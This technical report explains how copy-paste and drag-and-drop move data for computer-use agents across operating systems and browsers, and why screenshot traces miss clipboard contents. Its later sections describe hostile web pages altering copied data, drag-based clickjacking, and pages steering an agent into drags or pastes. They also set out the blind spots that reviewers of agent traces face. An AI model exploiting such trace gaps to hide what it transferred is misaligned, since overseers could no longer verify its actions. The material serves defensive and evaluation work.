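# Clipboard and drag-and-drop transfers by computer-use agents

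## How copy and paste moves data without showing it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software by reading the screen and sending mouse and keyboard actions. It can fill in a web form or work through a spreadsheet without a special interface to either program. A program called the harness connects the model to the computer. It takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, which returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a key combination. The harness carries out the action, takes another screenshot, and repeats the process. The stored record of the session, called the trace, consists of the screenshots, actions, tool output and text the model wrote. Anyone who later wants to know what the agent did has to work from this record.

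Much office work consists of moving data from one program to another, and agents can do this as people do, by copying and pasting or by dragging. Each movement of data from a source to a destination is a transfer. Between the copy and the paste, the data is held in the clipboard, which all programs on the desktop share. The clipboard normally isn't visible on screen, so a trace made of screenshots doesn't show what it holds.

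### An account number, frame by frame

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier. The invoice is a PDF, open in a desktop viewer, and it gives the supplier's bank account number as 2041 7733. The payment form is a web page. The trace might hold six screenshots:

1. The PDF viewer shows the invoice, with the account number near the bottom.
2. The agent has dragged the mouse across the number, and the viewer highlights it.
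3. The agent has pressed Ctrl+C. The screenshot looks the same as the one before.
4. The agent has switched to the browser, which shows the payment form with an empty account field.
5. The agent has clicked in the field, and a text cursor appears there. The field now has focus, which means that it will receive the next keystroke or paste.
6. The agent has pressed Ctrl+V, and the field shows eight digits.

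A reviewer will conclude from this that the number was copied from the invoice to the form, and will usually be right. But the screenshots don't show four facts that would confirm this.

The last frame doesn't show that the digits came from the invoice. If the viewer ignored Ctrl+C, the paste inserted whatever an earlier step had left on the clipboard. The frames also don't show the exact contents of the transfer, which may include a line break after the last digit if the highlight caught one. They don't show the format either. The viewer may have offered the number as both plain and styled text, and the browser would have taken one of them. Finally, the clipboard's contents may have changed between frame 3 and frame 6, while the agent was switching windows.

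Better screenshots would not help much, because copying leaves no visible mark by design. Microsoft's *About the Clipboard* explains that a copy overwrites the clipboard's previous content without changing the document, and that a paste leaves the clipboard unchanged. Only the paste is visible, and it does not show what the clipboard held earlier.

### Formats and the clipboard owner

W3C's *Clipboard API and events* (2026), a working draft from the web's main standards body, models the system clipboard as holding one or more items. Each item has a list of representations, and each representation consists of a name and a sequence of bytes. The rest of this report calls a representation a format, such as plain text, HTML, an image or a list of files. In W3C's example, a range of spreadsheet cells can be on the clipboard as an image, an HTML table, plain text and comma-separated values, all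 at once. The model also includes a change count, but no field for the document, page or window that the data came from.

Microsoft's *Clipboard Operations* sets out the steps on Windows call by call. When the agent presses Ctrl+C, the PDF viewer opens the clipboard, which only one window can hold open at a time, and empties it, which makes the viewer's window the clipboard owner. The viewer then places the number on the clipboard in as many formats as it can, ordered from the most descriptive to the least, and closes the clipboard. When the agent presses Ctrl+V in the payment form, the browser opens the clipboard and chooses a format. A program typically takes the first format it recognises, so the source's order determines the choice, but it can use its own order of preference instead.

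The clipboard owner is the closest thing Windows has to a record of the source, but it is imprecise. According to Microsoft's *GetClipboardOwner function (winuser.h)*, the call returns the handle of a window, generally the one that last placed data on the clipboard. That handle can lead back to the PDF viewer, but it cannot distinguish between two invoices the viewer has had open in the same window, or between two numbers on one page. The clipboard can also hold data when it has no owner.

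### Data that does not exist until the paste

The viewer need not produce the data when the agent copies. It can register a format with an empty handle, and Windows sends the viewer a message when a program requests that format. Microsoft calls this delayed rendering. It saves work when a format takes a lot of processing to produce and may never be requested. For an application that offers only a single format that is easy to produce, such as text, Microsoft suggests placing the data on the clipboard directly if it is 4 KiB or less. An account number is far smaller than that, but a viewer that also offers styled text or an image might still delay those formats.

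With delayed rendering, the source application has to supply the data at paste time, even if the agent moved to another window long before. If the application is slow to respond, the paste is delayed. The Windows clipboard manager waits at most thirty seconds for the data, according to Microsoft's developer blog, although a program that keeps the clipboard open can wait longer. A harness that takes its screenshot after a fixed pause of a second or two could therefore capture an empty field and pass it to the model as the result of the paste.

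Closing the source can also affect what gets pasted. When the clipboard owner's window is about to close, Windows sends it a message to render every format it has offered but not yet rendered. Any format it fails to render disappears from the list. An agent that closes the invoice before pasting may therefore leave the browser with fewer formats to choose from.

A request for delayed data does not prove that somebody pasted. In Microsoft's *Why is my delay-rendered format being rendered too soon?* (2007), a customer reports receiving requests for a promised list of files during many operations, although nobody seemed to be looking at the data.

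### Change counters

Windows keeps a serial number for the clipboard, which a harness could record after the copy and compare just before the paste to detect a change. According to Microsoft's *GetClipboardSequenceNumber function (winuser.h)*, the number rises whenever the clipboard's contents change or the clipboard is emptied, but with delayed rendering it does not rise until the clipboard owner has rendered the changes. This implies two complications that Microsoft does not state explicitly. A single copy can raise the number more than once, because it involves both emptying and filling the clipboard. The number can also rise at the time of the paste, when the delayed data arrives, even if nobody has replaced the contents.

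The macOS counter has the opposite weakness. It increases each time ownership of the clipboard changes, according to Apple's *changeCount*. A developer on a mailing list of WineHQ, the project that runs Windows programs on other systems, observed that it does not increase when the existing owner only replaces the data for a format already offered. This is one developer's observation, and he was unsure about a related case, but it is consistent with Apple's wording, which refers to ownership, not data.

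A change in the clipboard counter does not prove that the account number has changed, and on macOS an unchanged counter may not quite prove that it is the same. Neither system's counter records why it changed, so a second copy by the agent, a copy by the user and a write by a background program all look alike.

### How macOS, X11 and Wayland differ

Apple calls the clipboard a pasteboard. The Linux windowing systems compared here are X11, which dates from the 1980s, and its successor Wayland, in which a program called the compositor draws the screen and passes messages between applications. The table compares Windows with the arrangements described in Apple's *NSPasteboard*, the X11 *Inter-Client Communication Conventions Manual* and Wayland's core protocol documentation.

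| | Windows | macOS | X11 | Wayland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data waits | System memory, or the owner if it delays rendering | Pasteboard server, or the owner if it has only promised the data | The owner | The source application |
| What a reader can learn about the source | A window handle | No listed method returns the owner | A window identifier | The formats on offer |
| Sign of a change | Sequence number | Change count | Timestamped event to the previous owner | Event to the application with keyboard focus |
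| Who can read | Any program, one at a time | Any running app, subject to per-app settings | Any client | The application with keyboard focus |

macOS is close to Windows in practice. An owner may promise data and supply it later, and Apple's *declareTypes(_:owner:)* requires that owner to stay alive for as long as the promise stands. Two features have no counterpart in the Windows pages. A user can set, app by app, how macOS treats access to the pasteboard, for any app that has triggered an access alert before; such an alert would be one of the few moments when a transfer becomes visible in a screenshot. The general pasteboard also takes part in Universal Clipboard, which shares copied items among a person's Apple devices, and Apple offers no programming interface to that feature. The source of a paste on a Mac may therefore be a telephone that appears in no frame of the trace.

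X11 has no central store. Programs exchange data through what the manual calls selections, each of which has an owner. To paste, the browser requests the selection in a particular format, and the owner converts its data and delivers the result. The browser does not have to identify which program is the owner. In effect, every paste works like delayed rendering. If the PDF viewer crashes after the copy, the number is lost unless a separate clipboard program has saved it. The *Clipboard Manager Specification* describes how an application can ask such a program to save its clipboard contents.

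Copying can also fail silently on X11. An application that claims a selection must give a timestamp. If the timestamp is older than the last change of ownership, or lies in the future, the request appears to succeed but the old owner stays in place. According to the manual, applications should check whether they became the owner. If an application skips this check after a failed request, the previous contents remain available and the next Ctrl+V inserts them. This is a stale paste, in which older contents arrive because the latest copy failed or had not finished.

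Wayland also leaves the data with the source application, which advertises a list of formats and sends the bytes through a pipe when another program requests one. Wayland differs in that the compositor announces the clipboard only to an application that is about to receive keyboard focus, or that has focus when the clipboard changes. A harness running in the background doesn't receive these announcements. To observe the clipboard, it would need something like Wayland's *Data control protocol*, a separate interface for reading and setting selections, and the compositor would have to support it.

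### The second Linux clipboard

On both Linux systems, a copy has already occurred by frame 2 of the example. X11 applications use at least two selections. Ctrl+C fills CLIPBOARD. PRIMARY holds the text the user last highlighted, without any copy command, and a middle-click usually pastes it. The manual also defines SECONDARY, but honnef.co's *Clipboards* (2023) remarks that nobody seems to use it. Wayland's optional *Primary selection* protocol reproduces PRIMARY, and most of the compositors in its support table implement it.

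PRIMARY and CLIPBOARD can easily hold different text. Suppose the payment form in frame 4 already contains the account number of last month's supplier, and the agent highlights it to overwrite it. Highlighting puts the old number into PRIMARY, while CLIPBOARD still holds the number from the invoice. Ctrl+V would now insert the right number and a middle click would insert the wrong one, but the screenshots before the paste are identical in both cases.

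Any tool that reports "the clipboard" on Linux must pick one of the two. For browsers, W3C's draft still has open notes about which clipboard a page should read from and write to.

### What a web page can do to a copy or a paste

When a user presses Ctrl+C on a web page, the browser fires a `copy` event, which a script on the page can respond to. If no script intervenes, the browser copies the highlighted text, and W3C recommends that it create both an HTML and a plain-text version. If a script cancels the event, the browser ignores the selection and writes the script's data to the clipboard, but the highlight looks the same. W3C's sample code puts "Hello, world!" on the clipboard, whatever the user had highlighted.

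Pasting works the same way in reverse. The browser fires a `paste` event before it inserts anything. A script can read the incoming data, cancel the insertion and put its own version into the field. Payment forms have innocent reasons to do this, for instance to remove the space from 2041 7733. If the supplier had published the account number on a web page instead of in a PDF, two scripts from two different companies could have edited it between the highlight and the field. W3C classes the alteration of copied data by scripts among nuisances, and the draft "does not attempt to prevent such nuisances". (Hostile uses of the same mechanism come later.)

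A page can also read and write the clipboard without these events, through the asynchronous Clipboard API, whose functions scripts call directly. `writeText` and `write` put data on the clipboard, and `readText` and `read` fetch it. A "Copy" button beside an account number would typically use `writeText`. No highlight appears, and if the page then displays "Copied", that message comes from the page itself and may not match what the script wrote.

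The newest part of this interface guards against changed contents. `read` returns only the list of formats and notes the change count. The script fetches the data for a particular format in a second step, which must fail if the count has changed in the meantime. WebKit, the engine behind Safari, already had a similar rule. Hsieh (2022) reported that it rejects a read if the count has changed since the user approved access. An ordinary Ctrl+V has no such protection. As the draft describes it, the browser inserts the most suitable content on the clipboard, and no step compares that content with anything seen earlier.

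A page can also listen for the `clipboardchange` event, which lists the standard formats now available and includes an identifier for the change. The browser derives the identifier separately for each site, so that sites cannot use it to link their records of a user, and resets it on restart. The browser may skip an event if the clipboard changes again first. These choices are sensible for privacy, but they mean that a script in the payment form could learn little more than that the clipboard had changed since the form opened.

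### Permissions, and whether an agent's click is a gesture

Unlimited access to these clipboard functions would let any page read whatever the user last copied. The page must therefore have focus, and under the W3C draft a script may read the clipboard only if the user has just interacted with a "Paste" element that the browser or operating system created. Writing is less restricted: a page may write if it has a standing permission to write without a user gesture, or if its script runs because the user chose a built-in cut or copy command. Otherwise, the browser decides whether to grant permission.

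Practice has been less uniform. Willee (2024), who was updating the clipboard pages of MDN, a widely used reference for web developers, called the situation confusing and asked whether a gesture had replaced the read permission. The June 2026 draft still describes a single clipboard permission but refers to four a few lines later. Goulikar (2024) noted that Firefox required a recent gesture for asynchronous writes, while Chromium, the basis of Chrome and Edge, did not yet. An earlier demonstration page by snianu, a participant in the same standards discussions, wrote to the clipboard whenever it loaded, without a click. Browsers may have added restrictions since then, but in any that still allow such writes, opening the payment form could change what the agent is about to paste into it.

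All of this depends on a user gesture. The rules were written for human users rather than agents, but the browser does not check who or what pressed the button. MDN's *Transient activation* describes a state that a window enters when the browser generates certain events while the window has focus. Pressing a mouse button or most keys counts, but moving the mouse or turning the wheel does not. The state expires after a short time. WebKit's *The User Activation API* describes an internal timer, attached to the browser tab, that runs for perhaps a few seconds.

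The answer then depends on how the harness delivers its input. If it sends mouse and key events through the operating system, the browser receives them as it would a person's, and by MDN's definition they should count. Input from browser automation tools appears to count too. *Test for keyboard activation trigger for ENTER key*, part of the Web Platform Tests suite that browser makers share, uses an automated key press in place of a user's.

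W3C forbids synthetic copy and cut events, which a script creates inside the page, from changing the real clipboard, and synthetic paste events from revealing its contents. Browser extensions face a similar limit. In the Chromium discussion *Add support for emitting isTrusted=true events from the chrome extension content script*, a developer complains that the browser marks every click and keystroke from an extension's script as untrusted, and wants a way around this "other than for debugging". That phrase suggests that the debugging interface, which some harnesses use to send clicks and keys to a page, does produce trusted events. But a passing remark is weak evidence, and anyone relying on that interface would want to test it.

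For most agents, then, a click counts as a user gesture. The W3C lets browser makers extend clipboard access to other kinds of event if these are "likely to express user intention", and the whole gesture rule rests on that assumption. When an agent clicks "Next" on a payment form, the click comes from a model's prediction about a screenshot, and the clipboard's owner may be away from the computer, but the click still unlocks the same functions. In Chromium, any user gesture had long been enough for a page to write plain text to the clipboard, according to the undated notice *Enable clipboard access via Async Clipboard API in event handlers*. The agent's trace will record the click on "Next" but not what the page wrote to the clipboard as a result.

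### Why one paste can look different in two places, or invisible

The destination helps choose the format, so the same copied data can look different depending on where it is pasted. If the agent pastes the account number into an email, it may keep the invoice's typeface and colour because the mail program accepts styled text. Pasting it into the payment form gives only the digits. In W3C's spreadsheet example, a photo editor inserts a picture of the copied cells, and a text editor inserts their characters. A retired Apple guide advised programs to generally choose the richest format available, but a program can only choose from the formats it can read.

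The number of items can matter as well as the format. On macOS, one NSPasteboard reading method joins the text of all items on the pasteboard into a single string, while another returns data from only the first suitable item. Two Mac programs can therefore paste different amounts of text from the same copy, even when both work as documented.

These differences are harmless as long as the formats agree with each other, but no rule requires that. A script that handles the `copy` event sets the plain text and the HTML in separate calls, and W3C's procedure doesn't compare the two. A page could therefore offer one account number as HTML and another as plain text. If an agent pasted into a word processor to check the number and then into the payment form, it would see the HTML number but submit the plain-text one.

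Some fields hide the text pasted into them. W3C counts password fields among the places where a paste inserts text, but these fields display only a row of dots, and banks sometimes mask account numbers in the same way. Two account numbers of equal length produce the same row, so the agent can't tell them apart. An international account number can have more than thirty characters, and a box with room for twelve shows only one end of it. In a multi-line field, the pasted text may be above or below the visible part. If the agent misses the field and presses Ctrl+V with the focus on an ordinary part of the page, the browser inserts nothing but still fires the `paste` event, and a script on the page may receive the account number even though the screenshot does not change.

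## How drag-and-drop carries data between windows

Copying and pasting takes two commands and stores the data on the clipboard between them. Drag-and-drop transfers data in one gesture, in which the agent presses the mouse button on an item, moves the pointer to another window and releases the button. Suppose the payment form also asks for the invoice itself and has an upload area for attachments. The invoice is a PDF in a folder open in Explorer, the Windows file manager.

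### One drag on Windows, from press to drop

When the drag starts, Explorer builds a data object that holds everything the transfer carries. Microsoft's *Shell Data Object* explains that the object can hold the same data in several formats, along with auxiliary items that describe the transfer, such as whether the target should copy or move a file. These auxiliary items don't appear on screen.

Explorer then calls a Windows function that runs until the drag ends. Microsoft's *DoDragDrop function (ole2.h)* describes the sequence:

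1. Windows finds the window under the pointer and checks whether it accepts drops.
2. If it does, Windows notifies the target program. The target can list the formats in the data object, and it returns the effect a drop would have: copy, move, link or none.
3. Windows passes this effect to the source, which changes the pointer to match.
4. Windows repeats these steps as the pointer moves or the agent presses a key such as Ctrl.
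5. When the agent releases the button, the source confirms the drop, and the target extracts the formats it wants. Windows returns the final effect to the source, which may then have to delete the original.

A program receives the data object as soon as the pointer enters its window. Microsoft's *IDropTarget::DragOver method (oleidl.h)* notes that the target can use the object while the pointer is still moving, and mentions no rule like the one for web pages, which withholds the contents until the drop.

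### Why the clipboard stays the same

A copy and a drag can use the same kind of data object. For a copy, the source application places a pointer to the object on the clipboard. For a drag, it passes the object to `DoDragDrop`, and Windows gives it straight to the target. The drag doesn't write to the clipboard, so clipboard history records nothing new. If an agent copies an account number and then drags an invoice, the next Ctrl+V still inserts the account number.

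The source program gets more feedback from a drag than from a copy. According to Microsoft, the source receives no notification when another program takes a data object from the clipboard, but `DoDragDrop` returns when the drop is over. A transfer log could record the drop at that point.

The Linux systems also keep drags separate from the clipboard. On X11, the usual drag protocol uses its own selection. On Wayland, the compositor announces the available formats to the application under the pointer rather than the one with keyboard focus. The source and target applications each list the actions they support, and the compositor picks one. However, an agent normally has to highlight text before dragging it, so a text drag on Linux can still change the PRIMARY selection.

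### Copy, move or link

In Windows, dragging with Ctrl held generally makes a copy, Ctrl+Shift makes a link, and Shift or no key makes a move. When no key is held, however, Explorer moves the file if the source and destination are on the same drive and copies it if they are on different drives, according to Microsoft's *Will dragging a file result in a move or a copy?*

Because of this rule, an agent that drags the invoice into a shared folder may unintentionally remove it from its original folder. The drag copies the invoice if the shared folder is on a network drive, but moves it if the shared folder is a synchronised folder on the computer's own drive. Holding Ctrl would force a copy, but a drag action that specifies only two points can't include a held key.

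Explorer shows whether it will move or copy an item. Microsoft (2021) describes a small label that reads "Move to" and the folder's name, and changes to "Copy to" when the user holds Ctrl. The label appears only during the drag, so an agent would have to take a screenshot before releasing the mouse button to see it.

The effect that Windows returns to the source doesn't reliably show whether a file was moved. Explorer normally uses what Microsoft calls an optimized move, in which the target moves the file itself, so the source has nothing to delete. Microsoft's *Handling Shell Data Transfer Scenarios* explains that the target then typically returns "none" or "copy", because "move" would instruct the source to delete the original. Raymond (2004), writing on Microsoft's developer blog, adds that a source will usually get "move" back only for data other than files. A harness that recorded the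 returned effect could therefore log a copy when the file had been moved. Microsoft's *Dragging a shell object, part 3* (2004) suggests querying the data object for the effect actually performed, at least when the target is the Windows shell. Checking whether the file is still at its old path would be simpler.

### What a web page can see during a drag

WHATWG, which maintains the HTML standard, calls the standard's version of the data object the drag data store in *Drag and drop*. For a dragged file, the store holds the name and contents. For highlighted text, it holds the text, and the browser may add an HTML version. The browser also adds the addresses of any links or images in the selection, along with machine-readable data embedded in that part of the page.

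A script on the source page can write other data to the store when the drag begins. In WHATWG's sample code, a list item shows only the word "Apples" on screen, but dragging it carries the value `fruit-apple` in a private format.

What scripts can do with the store depends on the stage of the drag:

- At the start, a script on the source page can read and write the data.
- During the drag, the store is in protected mode. Scripts can see the types of data on offer, but a request for a value returns an empty string. For files, the list of types contains only the word "Files".
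- At the drop, scripts on the target page can read the data but not change it.

The payment form can therefore highlight its upload area when the agent drags a file toward it, but it gets the invoice's name and contents only if the agent releases the mouse button there.

The upload area also has to accept the drag. If no script on the page responds to the events the browser fires there, the operation becomes "none" and the drop fails. Text fields, however, accept plain text without a script. If the agent dragged the account number itself into the form, the browser might insert it at the pointer or at the end of the field. Digits already in the field would remain, whereas pasting over highlighted digits would replace them.

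Moves can also happen by accident inside the browser. Text dragged out of a form field moves by default, so dragging an account number from one field to another can empty the first. The browser copies other highlighted text by default. The pointer may not indicate which will happen, since *Intent to Ship*, a Chromium proposal, reports that the operation shown during a drag may not match the one the page's drop code receives.

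### What the before and after screenshots leave out

Suppose the trace has one screenshot from before the drag and one from after it. The table compares two destinations for the invoice.

| | Upload area on the payment form | Shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The invoice in an Explorer window and an empty upload area | The invoice in one Explorer window and the shared folder in another |
| After | A file name, if the page displays one | The invoice in the shared folder |
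| Not shown | The full path, the other formats and the contents the page received | The full path, any key the agent held, and whether the original is gone if its window is covered |

When an agent drags files from Explorer to a web page, Explorer's data object includes the full path of each file, in a format called CF_HDROP. The page gets only each file's name and contents. The full path matters when two suppliers both send a file called `invoice.pdf`, because the upload area looks the same whichever one the agent dragged.

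Some files have no such path. Microsoft explains that items dragged from FTP or web folders generally supply a name and a stream of contents instead. A program that accepts only paths would refuse these items, even though their icons look like those of other files.

The upload normally leaves the original file in place, since the HTML standard has no step that deletes a dragged file. For the shared folder, a reviewer needs to see the first window again or check the disk to tell whether the original is still there.

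### How hostile pages used drags

Browsers normally prevent a script on one site from reading another site's pages. A drag can cross that boundary because the user appears to have chosen to move the data. Older research on clickjacking, in which a page tricks users into clicking another site's concealed content, extended the technique to dragging. The attacker's page would display something harmless to drag, such as a puzzle piece. Dragging it could pull text out of a hidden frame showing another site, or drop the attacker's text into one.

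WHATWG justifies protected mode with an example. A user drags sensitive data from one page to another, and the pointer crosses a hostile page on the way. If scripts could read the data during the drag, the hostile page could copy it even though the user never dropped it there.

The standard also requires browsers to accept a drop only if the user ended the drag, so a script can't complete one. Browsers should not start a drag when a script moves a window while the user is holding down the mouse button. They should also remove active code from dragged HTML. Otherwise an attacker could persuade someone to drag content from a hostile page into an editable area of another site, where the code would run with that site's privileges.

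Browsers adopted these rules at different times. According to a Mozilla bug report, Firefox had implemented the read/write and read-only modes but not the protected mode, and reviewers approved patches to address this.

The requirement that a user end the drag is as weak a defence for agents as the clipboard's user-gesture rule, because a page that persuades an agent to drag something would probably satisfy the requirement.

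### How agents drag, and where it fails

Agents commonly drag with a single action that specifies a start point and an end point. *DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) shows an example in which an agent moves a text box in an image editor by giving two pairs of coordinates. The harness must convert this kind of action into a button press, one or more pointer movements and a release.

A drop can fail if the harness moves the pointer and releases the button too quickly. Under the HTML standard, the browser updates the drop target when the drag begins and then about every 350 milliseconds, give or take 200. If the harness jumps the pointer to the upload area and releases the button before the next update, the browser may still have the previous target. Browsers may update more often in practice, but a few intermediate movements and a short pause before the release should make the drop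 more reliable.

Browser automation can also generate the drag events by script inside the page. WHATWG comments that scripts cannot create a useful object for drag data, because the browser coordinates the real ones. A script can still build an object, fill it and send it with an artificial drop event, and some pages may accept it. The page then receives whatever the script supplied and Explorer is not involved, so a trace that records this as "dragged the invoice to the form" would be misleading.

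Many gestures that look like drags, such as moving a slider or selecting spreadsheet cells, involve no data object. If an agent presses on text that it has not yet highlighted, the movement highlights the text instead of carrying it, and releasing the button over a form transfers nothing. The agent can also release the button in the wrong place. If it releases just outside an upload area, there may be no valid target, and if it releases over a subfolder's icon, an invoice meant for the shared folder can end up in that subfolder.

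### How well models choose the two points

DragOn tests whether a model can find the right start and end points of a drag. Its authors work at H Company, which also develops Holo3, one of the models tested. Each example has a screenshot and an instruction, and the model must return two coordinates for each point. The authors calculated the correct regions from the geometry of the documents and pages they had rendered, so nobody had to label the screenshots. The private test set has 1,000 examples, divided equally among four tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the nine models.

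| Model | All tasks | Highlighting text | Selecting cells | Moving sliders | Resizing elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.7 | 7.6 | 37.2 | 57.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.7 | 9.2 | 28.0 | 45.6 | 20.0 |
| Holo3 35B-A3B | 23.2 | 20.8 | 34.4 | 14.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| The same Qwen model, trained on DragOn | 35.3 | 33.2 | 13.2 | 62.8 | 32.0 |

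The highlighting scores matter most for transfers, because the highlight determines what a copy contains. An agent that misses the last digit of 2041 7733 will copy a wrong account number. But the test is harsher than ordinary use, because some instructions ask for a few letters inside a word and the model has one attempt, while a working agent can look at the next screenshot and try again. The Claude models also ran without extended thinking, and later models may do better. The gain from training suggests that a shortage of examples explains much of the weakness.

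None of the four tasks drops data into another window. *Beyond Clicking* (2026) has a larger test of 5,333 examples, but it also concentrates on dragging across text. *ShowUI-π* (2025) comes closer to file transfers. Bout and colleagues report that its 505 test examples are split evenly among five domains, including a file manager, which accounts for about a hundred of them. *ShowUI-π* criticizes existing benchmarks for reducing a drag to two points and providing one screenshot per action, and instead has the model steer the pointer continuously.

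Larger collections of desktop tasks do not fill the gap. In OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real desktop applications, Bout and colleagues found that 50 of 361 tasks required a drag, mostly to select spreadsheet cells, highlight text or resize elements. For *GUI-360°*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1.2 million agent actions in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but they filtered out tasks that needed a second application, which made up 12 to 16 per cent of the candidate tasks for each program.

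## Four ways agents move text between applications, and what the trace keeps

An agent can move the account number from the invoice to the payment form in four ways without dragging. It can press the copy and paste shortcuts, call a clipboard function in the harness, run a shell command that writes the number to the clipboard, or read the number off the screen and type it. All four can put the same eight digits in the account field, but the trace records different actions for each.

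| Route | Actions in the trace | Is the number in the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | `Ctrl+C`, later `Ctrl+V` | No |
| Clipboard function | `copy_text("2041 7733")`, later `paste()` | Yes |
| Shell command | `xclip -selection clipboard < account.txt`, later `Ctrl+V` | No |
| Retyping | `type("2041 7733")` | Yes |

The model may also receive less than the trace holds, because some harnesses drop or shrink old screenshots before sending the next request.

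### Shortcuts and menu commands

In *LLaDA-UI*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) publish the prompts for a model they trained to operate phones, desktops and websites. In the desktop prompt, they instruct the model to copy and paste with keyboard shortcuts, so a copy appears in the trace as `Hotkey(keys=('ctrl','c'))`. This entry contains the keys but not the copied text, so a reviewer has to infer from the highlight in the screenshot what the agent meant to copy.

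Menu commands leave even less information in the trace. The phone prompt includes instructions to select the text, tap "copy" in the bar that appears, long-press the destination and tap "paste". The trace records each tap as a pair of coordinates, so a reviewer can't identify a copy without the matching screenshot. The same is true of right-click menus on a desktop.

The prompts tell the model to examine the current screenshot carefully, because a summary of earlier steps can overstate what they achieved. This is sensible for most actions, but a screenshot can't show whether a copy worked. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, each request contains only the current screenshot and the text of the model's latest response. By the time the digits appear in the payment form, the invoice is no longer in the model's input, so the model can check them only if it has repeated the number in its own text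 at each step.

*HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that sees up to three screenshots at a time. It shrinks the two older ones to half their width and height, and replaces anything older with a line of placeholder text. In the six-frame example, the invoice last appears in frame 3, but by frame 6 the model has only frames 4, 5 and 6. If the harness stores the original images, a reviewer can compare frames 3 and 6, which the model could not do.

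HybridCUA's action format creates another gap. Shortcuts, mouse clicks, typed text and shell commands all go through a single action called `bash`. A shortcut becomes a line in a short Python script that uses `pyautogui`, a library for sending mouse and keyboard input. One script can contain several such lines, and the harness returns one screenshot when the script finishes. An agent could therefore copy the number, switch windows, click in the account field and paste in one action, and the trace would not contain frames 3, 4 and 5.

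Harness designers have a reason to accept this. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of the same model on the same examples and tested them on OSWorld. The version with the single action scored 46.0 per cent, and the version with separate screen and shell tools scored 38.8 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Clipboard functions in the harness

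*ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of 436 tasks in professional Windows software such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, documents three clipboard functions. `copy_text` puts text on the clipboard, `copy_image` does the same for an image on the screen, and `paste` inserts the clipboard's contents.

Despite its name, `copy_text` puts text supplied by the model on the clipboard rather than copying it from another program. To move the account number, the model would read the digits on the invoice in the PDF viewer and write `copy_text("2041 7733")`. The trace then contains the exact text the agent put on the clipboard, which it never does with a shortcut. But if the model misread a digit, the clipboard holds the wrong number. The clipboard also lacks any styled text or other formats that the viewer would have offered, and on Windows the clipboard owner can no longer be traced to the viewer.

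A `copy_image` call records less, because it contains the number of a screen element and a description written by the model, but not the image. The number refers to a label that the benchmark draws on one screenshot, so it can't be interpreted without that screenshot. The description may also be wrong. In one of the benchmark's failure cases, GPT-4o planned to select the polygon tool and then gave the labels of neighbouring tools. If a model made the same mistake with `copy_image`, the description in the trace would match the image it wanted, but the clipboard would hold a different one.

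`paste` takes no arguments. A reviewer has to look back for the last copy and assume that nothing changed the clipboard in between.

It is unclear whether the model can check this. *ProSoftArena* lists clipboard contents and the titles of open windows among the agent's observations. That would let the model read the clipboard before pasting, which the requests in LLaDA-UI and HybridCUA do not allow. However, the prompt printed in the paper lists the inputs as the goal, the screenshots, a list of screen elements and the accessibility tree, which is a structured text description of the controls on the screen. This list omits both the clipboard and the window titles, but it may be incomplete, because a later line of the prompt instructs the model to look up the window titles.

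The results also don't show whether the functions help. The benchmark has only ten tasks that require several programs, and every agent tested failed all of them. The one task printed in full moves data from a mapping program to Excel by exporting a file, without using the clipboard.

Other harnesses have no clipboard function. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds its own desktop-control plugin to four agent programs: OpenClaw, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and Nous Research's Hermes. The plugin offers a screenshot tool and nine actions, including `type`, `keypress` and `drag`, but nothing for the clipboard. Because the plugin was written for the benchmark, we can't infer much from it about the computer-use tools that OpenAI and Anthropic ship. The agents could still reach the clipboard through a shell.

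### Shell commands that fill the clipboard

In one of the benchmark's 114 tasks, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 had to put a 100-line document into the note-taking program Joplin. The document contained a table, a code block and a checklist. The agent first printed the file in the shell with `cat`. Later it installed `xclip`, a Linux program that reads and writes the clipboard, and ran `xclip -selection clipboard < note_body.md`. It then clicked in the note and pressed Ctrl+V, and Joplin's preview displayed the table and the code. The run scored 0.96 out of 1. Li and colleagues describe the clipboard here as a pipe that carries exact bytes from the shell into the graphical program, without the delay of typing each character.

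The command that filled the clipboard contains the file's name but none of its text. That hardly matters in this run, because `cat` had already sent the text to the model and left it in the trace. But an agent could have skipped `cat` and pasted 100 lines that the model had never read. A reviewer would then have only the file name and whatever part of the note fit on the screen.

A file name also doesn't reliably show what the file contained. The benchmark starts every task from a fixed snapshot of the machine, so anyone can look up the contents of `note_body.md`, but on an office computer somebody may have edited the file since the transfer.

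Printing the file first may not be enough either. During reinforcement learning, HybridCUA limits shell command output to 1,000 characters per step. A 100-line document would probably exceed that, so a model under this limit could paste the whole document after reading only the beginning.

A shell command can also pick the account number out of the invoice without displaying it. On Linux, an agent might run this:

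```
pdftotext invoice.pdf - | grep -oE '[0-9]{4} [0-9]{4}' | head -1 | xclip -selection clipboard
```

The command extracts the text of the PDF, finds every pair of four-digit groups, keeps the first pair and puts it on the clipboard. If a customer number in the same pattern appears above the bank details, the customer number goes into the payment form. The trace contains the search rule but not the result. The command returns no output to the model, and the next screenshot looks unchanged.

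By default, `xclip` writes to PRIMARY rather than CLIPBOARD, so if the agent leaves out `-selection clipboard`, the next Ctrl+V pastes the old contents of CLIPBOARD. The only sign of the mistake in the action record is the missing option.

Some shell commands do contain the text. In another of the benchmark's tasks, an agent had to enter a Chinese name in an insurance form. It first tried the `type` action, but the field stayed empty because the tool drops characters outside the basic Latin set. It then put the name on the clipboard with `echo` and `xclip` and pressed Ctrl+V. The field still showed only its placeholder because, according to Li and colleagues, it had lost focus. Finally, the agent ran `xdotool type`, a shell command that simulates key presses, and the name appeared. All three attempts supplied the right name, but only the last entered it. Recorded text is therefore evidence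 of what an agent tried to enter, and a reviewer still needs the next screenshot to see whether it arrived.

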